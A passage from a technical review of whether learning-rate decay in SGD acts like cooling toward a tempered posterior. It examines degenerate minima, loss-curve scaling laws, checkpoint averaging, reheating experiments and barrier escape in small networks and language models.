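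They then trained a small two-layer network on 1,500 images of digits. The noise variance fell by a factor of about 300 during training, roughly in proportion to the gradient's size raised to the power 1.1. For purely vanishing noise, the power would be 2. SGD did best without decay, and decay over 95% of the run made its training loss 2.4 times higher. Decay lowered signSGD's loss from 0.077 to 0.066.

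Adam also did best without decay, which the comparison with signSGD would not suggest. Singh and colleagues explain that the gradient shrank faster than Adam's running estimate of its size, so the steps became smaller without any change in η. They measured the typical step falling from 33% to 2% of a full signSGD step.

The digits network is very small and can fit its training data almost perfectly, so these results aren't evidence that large language models should avoid decay. Singh and colleagues also say that their model can't explain why decaying over about 20 to 35% of a large training run works well. In their model, the best choice is no decay, very long decay, or anything within a broad range near full decay.

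The study weakens the case for inferring a temperature from a drop in loss. With signSGD, the loss falls after a learning-rate cut even when the noise vanishes at the minimum, because the steps have a fixed size. How thermal loss varies with the learning rate η can partly distinguish this effect from constant noise. A thermal loss proportional to η², as in this case, would suggest fixed steps. The linear relation that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-2 fits constant noise better.

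### What one temperature can still describe

A single temperature is still useful for some purposes. Near a quadratic minimum with d weights, the average temperature, η × trace(C)/(2Bd), is enough to predict how far the average loss will fall after a cut in η, as long as the weights stay in the valley and C doesn't change.

Cutting η also cools every direction by the same factor. In the valley with C = H, a tenfold cut lowers the two temperatures from 0.0005 and 0.000005 to 0.00005 and 0.0000005, and their ratio stays at 100. So it is reasonable to describe learning-rate decay as cooling even when the weights have no common temperature.

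A common temperature may also work for a group of directions with similar noise. The distribution within that group can be close to exp(−L/T), even if other directions are much hotter or colder. Sadrtdinov and colleagues' average temperature, which rises smoothly with the learning rate, is useful as a rough approximation of this kind.

These defences don't cover transitions between phases, which depend on how the noise compares in different valleys and along the path between them. For constant C, lowering η/B would still truly cool exp(−Φ/T), at least to a first approximation at small η/B. This distribution could have its own temperature transitions, where the advantage of a lower Φ starts to outweigh the advantage of more volume at low Φ. Because these transitions would depend on Φ, their temperatures could not be calculated from the loss L and its λ.

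## Does the analogy hold where the loss is degenerate?

Most of the SGD formulas so far describe minima where the loss curves upward in every direction. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) argues that this is not true of neural networks, because their minima are degenerate. In the flat directions of such a minimum, the thermal loss is smaller, cooling takes longer, and the gradient noise may disappear.

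### Thermal loss and cooling speed

For a single weight with constant, isotropic noise, integration by parts shows that the average of w × L′(w) under exp(−L/T) equals T in any valley. When L = w⁴, this product is 4L, so the thermal loss is T/4. When L = w², it is 2L, so the thermal loss is T/2. Both results agree with L* + λT, since λ is 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/2 for w².

The weight spreads more widely in the flatter valley, and its spread shrinks proportionally less with cooling. At T = 0.0001, its standard deviation is 0.058 for w⁴ and 0.007 for w². A tenfold drop in T narrows the first distribution by a factor of 1.8 and the second by 3.2. *Convergence of Langevin-Simulated Annealing algorithms with multiplicative noise* (2021) explains that in a valley that mixes several kinds of flatness, the width in each direction scales with its own power of T. The powers range from T^(1/2) in quadratic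 directions to T^(1/(2p)) where the loss rises as the power 2p.

SGD can follow this distribution too. Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, simulated SGD on x⁴/4 and found a distribution that was not a bell curve, with a spread proportional to η^(1/4). *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation* (2026) derived the result in one dimension, assuming two unproved conjectures. Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, proved it without the conjectures and in any number of dimensions. With isotropic noise, their limit is exp(−L/T). Their theorem requires a convex loss and, for flat minima, noise that does not vanish at the minimum.

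SGD takes longer to reach this distribution in a flat valley because the pull towards the bottom, 4w³, is very weak there. Substituting w = T^(1/4)y into the equation for SGD gives an equation for y in which T affects only the speed, so the relaxation time is proportional to 1/(η√T) steps. In continuous time, where each step lasts η, the relaxation time increases as T^(−1/2) when T falls, whereas in a quadratic valley it doesn't depend on T.

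At a fixed batch size, T is proportional to η, so cutting η tenfold means relaxation takes 10 times as many steps in a quadratic direction and about 32 times as many in a quartic one. The upper bound that Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee prove on the number of steps grows a thousandfold, but the scaling argument suggests that SGD converges faster than this.

These delays distort any estimate of λ from a drop in loss. Suppose L = u² + v⁴, so that λ = 3/4, and the weights have reached equilibrium at η = 0.01 and T = 0.0001. We then cut both η and T tenfold. After 1,000 steps, the thermal loss has fallen by about 88% in u, close to the full 90%, but by only about 13% in v. The total drop is 0.000047. If we assume the loss follows L* + λT and divide this drop by the fall in T, we get λ ≈ 0.53, close to the 1/2 that u alone would give. The v direction needs on the order of 300,000 steps to reach its new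 equilibrium.

### Drifting along the bottom

So far the minimum has been a single point. In a network, many weight settings can share the lowest loss, forming curves and surfaces along which the weights can move. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies where the weights go at very low temperature under Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent plus isotropic Gaussian noise. The loss is the empirical loss on a fixed data set, and its minimum is zero. When he interprets the equation as SGD, he scales the noise so that T = η.

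His main example is L = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), which is zero on both coordinate axes. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, and writing a and b for the weights, it becomes

L = a⁴b²

Near a point on the a-axis away from the origin, the loss rises like b², so λ = 1/2. Near the b-axis it rises like a⁴, so λ = 1/4.

Suppose the weights start on the a-axis at a = 1. The steep direction b relaxes quickly, while a changes slowly. At each value of a, the jitter in b produces an average loss of T/2, whatever a is. The slope of the loss along the axis is 4L/a, so on average it pushes a towards zero with a force of

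4 × (T/2) / a = 2T/a

The loss is constant along the axis. The push towards the origin comes from the jitter in b, which keeps moving the weights off the axis to points where the loss slopes down towards the origin. This push grows stronger as a shrinks, and in Larsson's limit the weights must eventually reach the origin.

From there the weights continue along the b-axis and don't return. On that axis a is the fast direction, and its thermal loss is T/4. A weaker push of T/(2b) still points towards the origin, but it can't trap the weights there. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, both axes have the same λ, and the weights stop at the origin, where the volume has an extra logarithmic factor.

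For a general loss, Larsson divides the zero-loss set into pieces on which λ and the logarithmic factor are constant, and derives a candidate process for how the weights move on each piece. Within the region he studies, the weights can leave a piece only by reaching a more singular one, which usually has a smaller λ. This would explain why the weights favor degenerate solutions without needing to cross a barrier, as long as the zero-loss set connects the solutions.

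This drift lowers λ while the minimum loss and T stay the same, whereas in a temperature transition a lower loss offsets a larger λ. The average loss also drops, from T/2 to T/4 in the example, even though the learning rate hasn't changed.

At equal loss, a posterior also favors more degenerate solutions. Levine notes that the most degenerate of the optimal solutions gain posterior share as n grows, and lowering T at fixed data has the same effect. The gain is slow, however. If λ is 1/2 in one region and 1/4 in another, a tenfold cooling multiplies the odds of the second by only 1.8. Estimating λ throughout a run could help distinguish a transition to lower loss, in which λ would rise, from a drift at equal loss, in which it would fall.

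Learning-rate decay would mostly interrupt this drift, because one unit of time in Larsson's equation corresponds to 1/η² steps. By that equation, getting from a = 1 to the origin takes 0.5/η² steps on average, or 5,000 steps at η = 0.01 and 500,000 at η = 0.001. Most of the movement would therefore happen before the learning rate is cut.

Larsson has not proved that the Langevin process converges weakly to his candidate, meaning that the distribution of its paths approaches that of the candidate. Joining the motions on the separate pieces into one process also remains an open problem. His methods don't immediately extend to non-isotropic noise, such as noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, a case he singles out as particularly interesting. He also requires the loss to be real-analytic, meaning that it equals its power series near every point. This excludes networks with ReLU units,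 whose output has a kink.

### SGD on small degenerate landscapes

Simulations with one or two weights show how much the noise matters. The models have the form f(x) = Q(w) × x, where Q is a polynomial, and the labels are random noise. The loss is then a constant multiple of Q² plus a constant, so every zero of Q is a minimum. The main runs used η = 0.01 and B = 20. In all four landscapes, a cold posterior favours the most degenerate minimum.

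| Q² | λ of the minima | Where a cold posterior concentrates | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 and 1/4 | w₀ | Almost all runs reached w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | 1/4 and 1/6 | w₀ | No run that started near −w₀ left it |
| (a² + b²)²a² | 1/2 on the line a = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Origin | Runs drifted slowly towards the origin |
| (a² + b²)²a⁴ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin | Origin, very slowly | Runs stayed where they met the line |

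In the first and third landscapes, the endpoints matched a cold posterior in direction, but the distributions had different shapes. In the fourth, the origin is more degenerate than the line only by a logarithmic factor, so the posterior is only weakly weighted toward it at any realistic n, which makes this failure of the analogy less striking than it looks. The mismatch is clearest in the second landscape, because a barrier separates two minima with different λ.

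The success in the first landscape is probably weak evidence about temperature. With w₀ = 1.8, the curvature at −w₀ is 168 for half the squared error, so η = 0.01 is 84% of the stability limit 2/h. The curvature varies between batches, and η exceeds the limit for about a quarter of them. Runs can therefore leave this valley because their steps are too long to be stable there. The other simulation results support this explanation. Sharper minima were easier to escape even though the barrier was higher, and changing B had much less effect than changing η. If the temperature η/B controlled the escapes, B and η would matter equally.

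Runs stick to the flatter minima because the gradient noise vanishes there. In these models, each example's gradient has the slope of Q as a factor, so it is zero wherever Q is flat. For the model f(x) = w²x, the loss is w⁴/2, and near the minimum the gradient noise has variance 4w²/B. The one-dimensional density formula from the previous section then behaves like 1/w² near zero. Its integral is infinite, so it does not define a distribution, and the probability collects at w = 0 instead. A posterior at temperature T would keep a thermal loss of T/4 in this valley, whereas SGD would eventually have none. SGD gets there very slowly, because close to the minimum the logarithm of w falls by only about 2η²/B per step on average, or 0.00001 in these runs.

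Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee's theorem excludes this case, which may be common in neural networks because a direction that leaves the network's output unchanged has zero gradient for every example. If the loss is flat only because the effects on different examples cancel, gradient noise can remain.

In the third landscape, noise across the line still pushes the runs off it, and the slope then carries them towards the origin. This resembles Larsson's mechanism, but the drift slows as the runs approach the origin instead of speeding up. Across the line at distance b from the origin, the curvature and the noise variance are both proportional to b⁴, so the jitter has the same width everywhere. The drift towards the origin is about η²b³/B per step. At half the distance, it is one eighth as strong, whereas under isotropic noise it would be twice as strong. This fits the simulations, where the runs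 slowed sharply near the origin and had not reached it after 5,000 steps.

### A temperature that depends on λ

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, build the degeneracy into the temperature itself. They treat the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which narrow passages and dead ends slow a particle down. In a region where λ is constant, they derive the local steady state

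exp(−ηL/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s)

D is a diffusion coefficient, and ξ is the length scale over which D averages the motion. The spectral dimension s measures how quickly SGD spreads through the weights it can reach. In our notation, the local temperature is T = D/η, so the steady state is a tempered posterior, apart from the prior.

Two phases with different λ then have different temperatures. With ξ = 0.5 and s = 10, a phase with λ = 15 has D = 2 and a phase with λ = 20 has D = 4, so the second is twice as hot. No single value of T describes both. We can't rank the phases with the crossing condition for a posterior, or with the local formula, which gives the relative probability of points within one phase. The share of SGD runs in each phase depends on how often runs cross in each direction.

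Which phase is hotter also depends on ξ. With ξ = 2, D is 1/2 for λ = 15 and 1/4 for λ = 20, so the order reverses. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say that a small λ means a higher diffusion coefficient, but their formula gives that result only for ξ above 1, and they use ξ = 0.5 in their main comparison.

The role of the learning rate is also unclear. If D stays the same, lowering η raises D/η, so learning-rate decay would be a form of heating. In the ordinary theory, D is proportional to η², so D/η falls when η is lowered. The paper's formula for D depends on η only indirectly, through s, which correlated with the learning rate in networks trained on MNIST.

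The derivation assumes a large batch size B, a small learning rate η, a steady state and noise that a single number can describe. The justification for the last assumption is that the noise matrix comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as η falls or B grows. But the whole matrix shrinks to zero in that limit. If the noise is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, that ratio doesn't change, so the argument doesn't show that the noise becomes isotropic.

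Their experiments support slow diffusion more than they support the temperature formula. They measured how far the weights had moved after t steps and fitted a power of t, whose exponent would be 0.5 for ordinary Brownian motion. The exponent was 0.33 for a language model with one million parameters, 0.49 for one with 33 million, and 0.004 for the image classifier ResNet-18, whose weights hardly moved. The fits were very close, but the team calculated s from the fitted exponent and an estimate of λ, so a close fit doesn't test whether λ controls the motion.

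They tested the steady state on a small problem, classifying 512 points that form two interleaved half-moons. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units from 500 random starting points and discarded the runs that had not converged. They grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior. After they adjusted the SGD shares using ξ = 0.5, the two sets of shares nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

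The agreement is weaker evidence than that number suggests. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose ξ by comparing the formula with the same SGD runs. They started their posterior sampler, a Langevin method with minibatch gradients, from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and λ, so the reference was not independent of SGD. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the convergence guarantees for this sampler probably don't hold in degenerate landscapes. Each SGD run lasted only about 800 steps, too few to equilibrate a flat direction at η = 0.01. Every run used the same learning rate, so the experiment can't show whether cooling would change the clusters' shares.

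## What do measurements show when the learning rate is cut?

The most direct evidence comes from language models, where several teams have changed only the learning-rate schedule and recorded the loss. Most of the results fit reading (a), in which fluctuations shrink inside one valley. The results are much weaker evidence about whether the weights follow exp(−L/T) while this happens.

### The river and the valley

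Much of the later work starts from the river-valley picture that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2024. In its simplest version, the river is a single very flat direction of the loss, and the hillsides are the many steep ones. They prove that k steps of SGD at a constant learning rate η move the weights about as far along the river as exact, continuous gradient descent would in time ηk. The average loss exceeds the loss on the river by an amount proportional to η. During a suitable decay, this excess shrinks at least as fast as the learning rate.

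The SGD theorems assume a single valley with a straight river, equally strong Gaussian noise in every hillside direction, and no noise along the river. They therefore show that shrinking fluctuations could produce the drop, but they can't rule out a second phase in a real network.

Liu and colleagues reduce the picture to two weights:

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here x is the distance from the river, y is the position along it, c(y) is the height of the river bed, and a(y) is the curvature across the valley. The weight x quickly reaches a steady level of jitter, while y changes slowly. Since the thermal loss of SGD doesn't depend on the curvature, cutting the learning rate late in training should lower the loss by about as much as cutting it early, even if the valley has narrowed by then.

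Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, trained language models at a constant learning rate and then suddenly cut the rate. The length of the first stage had little effect on the size or speed of the resulting drop in loss. If the cut released a mechanism that the first stage had slowly prepared, the length of that stage would probably matter more.

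### The size of the drop in GPT-2

The GPT-2 runs behind Liu and colleagues' linear fit used Adam and had 10,000 steps each. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over the first 2,000, stayed there for 7,000, and fell along a cosine curve to a final value η_min over the last 1,000. Only η_min differed between the runs. The fitted line for the final validation loss was

L = 3.145 + 110 × η_min

When the learning rate is cut from 0.0006 to 0.00005, where the loss was lowest, the line falls by 110 × 0.00055, or about 0.06. The same formula gives a total thermal loss of 0.066 at 0.0006, so the decay removes more than nine tenths of it.

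A single straight line fits the runs down to an η of about 0.00005, which is evidence against a sizeable switch of phase during the decay. If the weights had moved to a lower-loss phase once η fell below some threshold, the runs that ended below that threshold would lie on a second line with a lower floor, separated from the first by a jump. However, 1,000 steps may be too few for a switch that depends on a rare crossing between valleys. As explained earlier, a straight line is also not evidence for exp(−L/T).

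The slope of 110 gives a rough count of the steep directions. Adam behaves somewhat like signSGD, for which Liu and colleagues calculate a thermal loss of about 0.31ησ per direction, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. They estimated σ from minibatches as 0.00007, so a slope of 110 requires about 5 million directions, or 4% of the network's 124 million weights. This count assumes that the noise in the steep directions is about average. Because noise aligns with curvature, it could plausibly be ten times stronger there, in which case half a million directions would produce the same slope.

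### How fast the loss falls

Below η_min ≈ 0.00005 the loss rises again, although the line predicts a further fall of 0.0055 between there and zero. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that the decay was too fast, rests on a formula for how the jitter relaxes. After a sudden cut from η_old to η_new, the thermal loss after t steps is

new level + (old level − new level) × exp(−2aη_new t)

Each step removes a fraction 2aη_new of the remaining excess. In a direction with curvature a = 10, the excess halves in about 7 steps after the learning rate is cut from 0.01 to 0.005. Cutting it to 0.001 instead gives a lower final level, but the excess takes 35 steps to halve. In a direction with a = 0.1, halving the excess after the same cut takes 3,500 steps.

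The best compromise for a single direction starts with an immediate halving of the rate. To a good approximation, the jitter stays the same in the next step if η keeps its old value, and also if η is zero. The variance is a quadratic function of η, so it is lowest midway between the two. After this first halving, the best rate falls as

η_t = (η/2) / (1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη)

By this formula, reaching zero takes infinitely long. Liu and colleagues simulated a bowl with 10,000 directions, each with curvature 2, starting from η = 0.1. The best schedule had the predicted t_h of 10 steps. When they gave the directions curvatures from 0.01 to 100, the flatter directions kept more of their thermal loss.

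Lost progress along the river probably did not cause the upturn in GPT-2, because ending at zero instead of 0.00005 reduces the sum of the learning rates over the run by only about 0.5%. Another possible cause is that the decay was too short, in which case a longer one should move the best η_min closer to zero. When Luo and colleagues searched for the best schedule over 24,000 steps, they found one that decayed over about 6,000 steps and ended below a twentieth of the peak rate, which fits this explanation.

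The exponential curve itself does not match the measurements well. Luo and colleagues cut the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps and compared the loss with that of an uncut run at the same sum of learning rates. The difference after x steps was close to

0.13 × (1 − (1 + 0.21x)^(−0.15))

This gives a drop of 0.048 after 100 steps, 0.072 after 1,000 and 0.081 after 3,000. The best exponential fit had nearly levelled off after 500 steps and missed the slow rise that followed.

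The slow rise is inconsistent with a valley that has a single curvature, but consistent with reading (a). In a valley with many curvatures, each direction relaxes exponentially at its own speed, and the sum can look like a power law. Luo and colleagues prove this for SGD on a bowl whose curvatures and noise strengths follow certain power-law distributions. Degenerate directions could have a similar effect, because the loss w⁴ falls as 1/t² under gradient descent without noise. We therefore can't distinguish many curvatures from degeneracy by the shape of the curve alone.

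In the theorem for a fixed bowl, the fraction of the drop completed depends only on the sum of the learning rates since the cut, but in the measurements, the drop was further along for the same sum when the new rate was smaller. Luo and colleagues suspect that the lower rate changes the landscape around the weights, since SGD can settle in sharper places when its steps are shorter. This would be a small effect of the kind that reading (c) describes, where the step length matters apart from the noise.

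### Predicting whole loss curves

If a cut only shrinks fluctuations, its effect should be predictable from the learning rates alone. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, tested such a formula on a language model with 594 million parameters. They fitted it to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule, and obtained

L = 2.628 + 0.429 × S₁^(−0.55) − 0.411 × S₂

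S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, which measures progress along the river. S₂ measures cooling. Each cut adds its size to S₂ at every later step, with a weight that shrinks by 0.1% per step, so a cut of size Δη eventually lowers the loss by 0.411 × 1,000 × Δη. A complete decay from 0.0002 to zero eventually lowers the loss by about 0.08.

With these coefficients fixed, Tissue and colleagues predicted the loss in 60,000-step runs under schedules they had not used in the fit. The mean error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.006 at a loss near 2.8.

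The formula's fixed memory is a weakness because the predicted loss then approaches its new level exponentially, at the same speed whatever the new rate. Luo and colleagues replaced it with their power law, in which the speed depends on the new rate. They fitted both formulas to three runs at each of three model sizes (25, 100 and 400 million parameters), then predicted the loss for other schedules and for runs three times as long. Their formula had mean absolute errors of 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053, compared with 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071 for the earlier formula. Changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation of about 0.001 in the loss.

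The most useful result on transitions comes from a run with a series of small learning-rate cuts, 90 steps apart. Luo and colleagues found that each cut lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with little influence from earlier cuts. In a temperature transition, the cut that carried the posterior across the critical temperature would lower the loss far more than its neighbours, but no cut stood out in this way. As in GPT-2, the short stages limit the test, because a slow transition would spread over several of them.

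*Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds a cooling term based on S₂ to a formula for models that learn from both text and captioned images. The term's coefficient differs between the two kinds of data. Text loss is worse when the mixture contains little text, and annealing recovers a substantial part of that deficit. On captions, the gain from annealing hardly depends on model size and shrinks slightly as text becomes scarcer. These differences don't require a change of phase, because each loss has its own curvature, so the same jitter in the weights can raise the two losses by different amounts.

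None of these formulas contains a term for a phase change, and their remaining errors are small enough that a large phase change is unlikely. One that lowers the average loss by only 0.003 could still go unnoticed.

### A drop without a temperature

A similar loss curve can be derived without any thermal reasoning. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem about convex losses, which have no separate valleys, to calculate an upper bound on the loss after any sequence of learning rates. For a warmup-stable-decay schedule without warmup, the bound declines slowly during the constant stage and falls suddenly during the decay, much like the loss of a real language model.

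The bound depends on the distance D from the starting weights to the minimum and on the largest typical gradient size G. For K steps at the best constant rate, it is

(DG/√K) × √(1 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K−1))

The sum under the root grows like log K. Decaying the rate over a fixed final fraction of the run removes this growth. At K = 100,000, the factor multiplying DG/√K is about 3.6 for a constant rate and about 2.7 when the rate decays linearly over the last 20% of the run, so the bound is about a quarter lower.

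An upper bound can drop even if the loss does not, so Schaipp and colleagues also computed worst-case examples, which give a lower bound, and found that it fell in the same way. The actual loss did too when they ran gradient descent on a convex, piecewise-linear loss with two weights.

Even without gradient noise, a sharp edge can make the average loss proportional to the learning rate η, as it is in GPT-2. For example, the loss L = |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum, so plain gradient descent takes steps of fixed length and jumps back and forth across the minimum, as signSGD does in a bowl. The average loss is then η/2. A straight-line plot of loss against η could therefore come from either a noisy bowl or a noiseless edge.

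Other evidence favours noise. Larger batches can replace a lower learning rate, which they could not do if overshooting at sharp edges caused all of the excess. The convex account is also compatible with noise, because it only requires that gradients do not shrink to zero. When Schaipp and colleagues assumed that the gradient size fell during training, the sudden drop was no longer clearly visible. They mention both sharp edges and minibatch noise as possible reasons that real gradients stay large.

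The theory also predicted that the best learning rate for a full linear decay should be about twice the best rate for a schedule that decays over the last 20%. A sweep with a 124-million-parameter model closely matched this prediction, and the full linear decay reached a loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best 20% decay. The theory covers SGD on convex losses, but these models have non-convex losses and were trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why the match is so good.

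Results from the toy language of Wen and colleagues support the same conclusion. The language pairs cities with the names of their residents. The model has one parameter for each city-name pair, and its loss is convex. For a given city, the total curvature at the minimum is one minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. This is 0.5 if two names each have a probability of 50% and about 0.02 if one name has a probability of 99%, so predictable cities form the river and unpredictable ones form the hillsides. Trained on 3,600 cities with ten possible names, the model reproduced the slow decline in loss and the sudden drop when the learning rate was cut.

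Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences built from these cities. Decay helped more for cities with less predictable names, with a rank correlation of 0.39. For cities with predictable names, the average loss was slightly higher with decay than without it. A sudden drop in loss, and even different gains for different kinds of data, can therefore occur in a model with only one valley.

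### Averaging instead of cooling

If fluctuations cause the excess loss, averaging checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) should reduce it without any decay. If two checkpoints come from the same bowl-shaped valley and their fluctuations are independent, their average has half the variance and so half the thermal loss. Averaging ten such checkpoints leaves a tenth of the thermal loss, the same as cutting η tenfold. For GPT-2 at η = 0.0006, averaging two checkpoints would reduce the thermal loss from 0.066 to 0.033, and averaging ten would reduce it to about 0.007.

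The test is informative because the network never trains at a lower temperature. If the checkpoints lay in two valleys with a ridge between them, their average would fall on or near the ridge and have a higher loss.

Wen and colleagues made a simple version of this measurement with a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate and computed the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss was lower between the two checkpoints than at either end. In a second run from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, they decayed the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. This time the loss fell smoothly along the line from the weights at the start of the decay to those at the end.

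The second result shows that no barrier separates the model before the decay from the one after it, at least along this path. This is evidence against a switch between separated valleys, but it doesn't exclude a move to a more degenerate or less degenerate part of a connected low-loss region, like the drift along the zero-loss set in Larsson's theory. A stricter test of reading (a) would compare the sizes of the two drops in loss. In a bowl, ignoring progress along the river, the drop midway between two constant-rate checkpoints should be about half as large as the drop from a complete decay.

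Published results with full averaging are favourable but incomplete. Wen and colleagues cite Sanyal and others (2023), who found that averaging improved language models early in cosine schedules, when the learning rate is still high. They also cite Defazio and others (2024), who found that suitable averaging at a constant rate could beat a cosine schedule. However, Luo and colleagues report that the same method performs worse than warmup-stable-decay. *WSM* (2025) applies the idea to pre-training with a schedule that merges checkpoints and does not decay the learning rate.

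Averaging can fall short of decay even if the network learns nothing extra during decay, because the average includes older positions along the river. In a 100,000-step run by Schaipp and colleagues, the loss took about 6,000 steps to fall by 0.01 at a constant learning rate. An average over the last 6,000 steps is centred 3,000 steps in the past, which adds about 0.005 to the loss. If the valley bends, the average of points near its floor can also lie partway up a hillside.

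Even complete recovery would not show how the weights are distributed. Halving the variance halves the thermal loss in a bowl whether or not the jitter is Gaussian, and whether the noise is even or uneven. Averaging also lowers the loss when the weights jump across a sharp edge without noise, because points on opposite sides partly cancel.

### Raising the learning rate again

Reheating, or raising the learning rate back to its old value, can help distinguish a change of phase from a reduction in jitter. If the cut only reduced the jitter, the old thermal loss should return, apart from the progress made in the meantime. If the network moved to a new phase, it may stay there for a while after the rate rises, which physicists call hysteresis.

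In the two-phase example from the section on temperature transitions, a network in phase A, which has the higher floor, has an expected loss of 0.105 at 1/T = 1,000. If it moves to phase B on cooling and stays there when the temperature returns to its old value, its expected loss is 0.01 lower, at 0.095, until it goes back to A. A posterior at equilibrium would go back at once, so if the loss returns to its old value with the temperature, that rules out a persistent change but not an equilibrium transition.

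Tissue and colleagues tested their formula on a schedule that repeatedly lowered and raised the learning rate. The prediction was again accurate, although the two runs used for fitting contained no such increases. In the formula, an increase raises the loss by exactly as much as an equal cut lowers it, once both have had time to act, so a lasting gain of 0.01 in each cycle would have added up to a visible error. Luo and colleagues obtained similarly good predictions for a 25-million-parameter model over 72,000 steps, including on a schedule whose learning rate moved between random values from 0.00003 to 0.0003.

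The loss lags behind the learning rate. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the rate and then raised it, the loss kept falling for some time after the rate began to rise. The delay was longer than when they raised the rate and then lowered it. The relaxation formula of Liu and colleagues predicts this asymmetry, so it need not be a sign of hysteresis. In the formula, thermal loss adjusts at a speed proportional to the learning rate η, so it responds more slowly when the rate turns at a low value than at a high one.

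Liu and colleagues designed another experiment to measure whether jitter pushes the weights along the river, but it also tests for hysteresis. They trained GPT-2 at a constant rate of 0.0003, 0.0006 or 0.0012, then moved every run to a final rate of 0.0006 over 3,000 steps, so one group warmed up, one stayed the same and one cooled. Plotted against the sum of learning rates, the final losses fell close to a single curve, with slightly lower values for the smaller starting rates. Whether a run approached 0.0006 from above or below made little difference. However, the experiment covered only early training, and its lowest rate was far above those at which a normal decay ends.

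Wen and colleagues reheated larger models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, after real decays. They trained on up to 200 billion tokens, lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, and returned it to the peak after each of the first two decays. At each of these points, the loss was within 0.006 of a separate run with a cosine schedule tuned to that length. With equal total computation, continuing from the decayed model worked about as well as going back to the checkpoint before the decay, and usually slightly better, so a short decay had not left the weights somewhere that made further training harder.

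A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens ended with a loss 0.04 higher after two successive cosine schedules than after two rounds of a constant learning rate followed by a short decay. When Wen and colleagues swapped the schedules for the second half of training, the models that had spent the first half mostly at a high rate still did better. They suspect that a long period at low learning rates harms a model in a way that does not show up in its loss at the time.

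This could be hysteresis, but some of it may come from less progress along the river. Over one cosine schedule, the average learning rate is 55% of the peak, compared with more than 90% for a constant rate with a short decay. With the coefficients Tissue and colleagues fitted to a model of similar size, this shortfall alone would raise the loss by roughly 0.04 over the whole run. The estimate is crude, because the data and peak rates differ and because a slow decay also removes thermal loss more completely. A fairer test would give both models the same sum of learning rates before reheating them.

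Apart from this case, the loss in the reheating experiments depends mainly on the sum of the learning rates and on the most recent ones. Any process that settles into one steady state at each learning rate would behave this way, whether or not that state has the form exp(−L/T).

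## Can cutting the learning rate change what the network has learned?

The loss curves in the previous section can all be explained without a change of solution, but they don't rule out a small change, or one that appears long after the learning rate is cut. The cut lowers the noise, which makes it harder for a run to leave the region it is in. But noise can also keep a feature from growing until the noise falls.

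### Cooling slows escape

Suppose a barrier of height 1 separates two valleys. For constant isotropic noise, a standard result from physics (Kramers's formula) puts the chance of crossing it in any one step at roughly

(η/2π) × √(h₁h₂) × exp(−1/T)

where h₁ is the curvature at the bottom of the valley and h₂ the downward curvature at the top of the barrier. Let both curvatures be 1, with η = 0.1 and T = 0.2, so that the barrier is 5T high, as in the earlier estimate of escape times. A run then takes about 9,300 steps on average to cross. After a tenfold cut in η, the average becomes 3 × 10²⁴ steps, far longer than any training run.

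A gradual decay helps only a little. If η and T fall linearly to zero over 10,000 steps, the run has about a 13% chance of crossing, compared with 66% over 10,000 steps at the original rate. Almost all of that 13% comes early in the decay. If the posterior switches valleys at T = 0.1, halfway through, the chance of crossing after the switch is about 1 in 7,000.

These numbers depend on the noise being Gaussian. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) notes that the exponentially long escape times led some researchers to attribute SGD's success to heavy-tailed noise, in which very large kicks are much more common. One such kick can carry the weights over a barrier that they would almost never cross through small kicks. A run can also change phase without crossing a barrier, for example by sliding off a saddle point, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

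### Drops at a constant learning rate

The sudden drops in the polygon network happened at a constant learning rate of 0.005. Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs, with B = 20. They started the runs near a high-loss square solution so that each run could pass through several other solutions as its loss fell. Seven of the 30 random seeds produced a transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100. The loss curves again had plateaus at the losses of known polygons, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimates of λ.

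In one sequence of drops, the network went from a square with a positive bias on one ignored input (loss 0.104) to the pentagon (0.069), and then to the pentagon with a positive bias (0.062). By the free-energy formula, the posterior crossings for these two steps are near n = 380 and n = 1,600, in the same order as in training. Between them, at about n = 600, the posterior moves to the hexagon, but no SGD run made that move.

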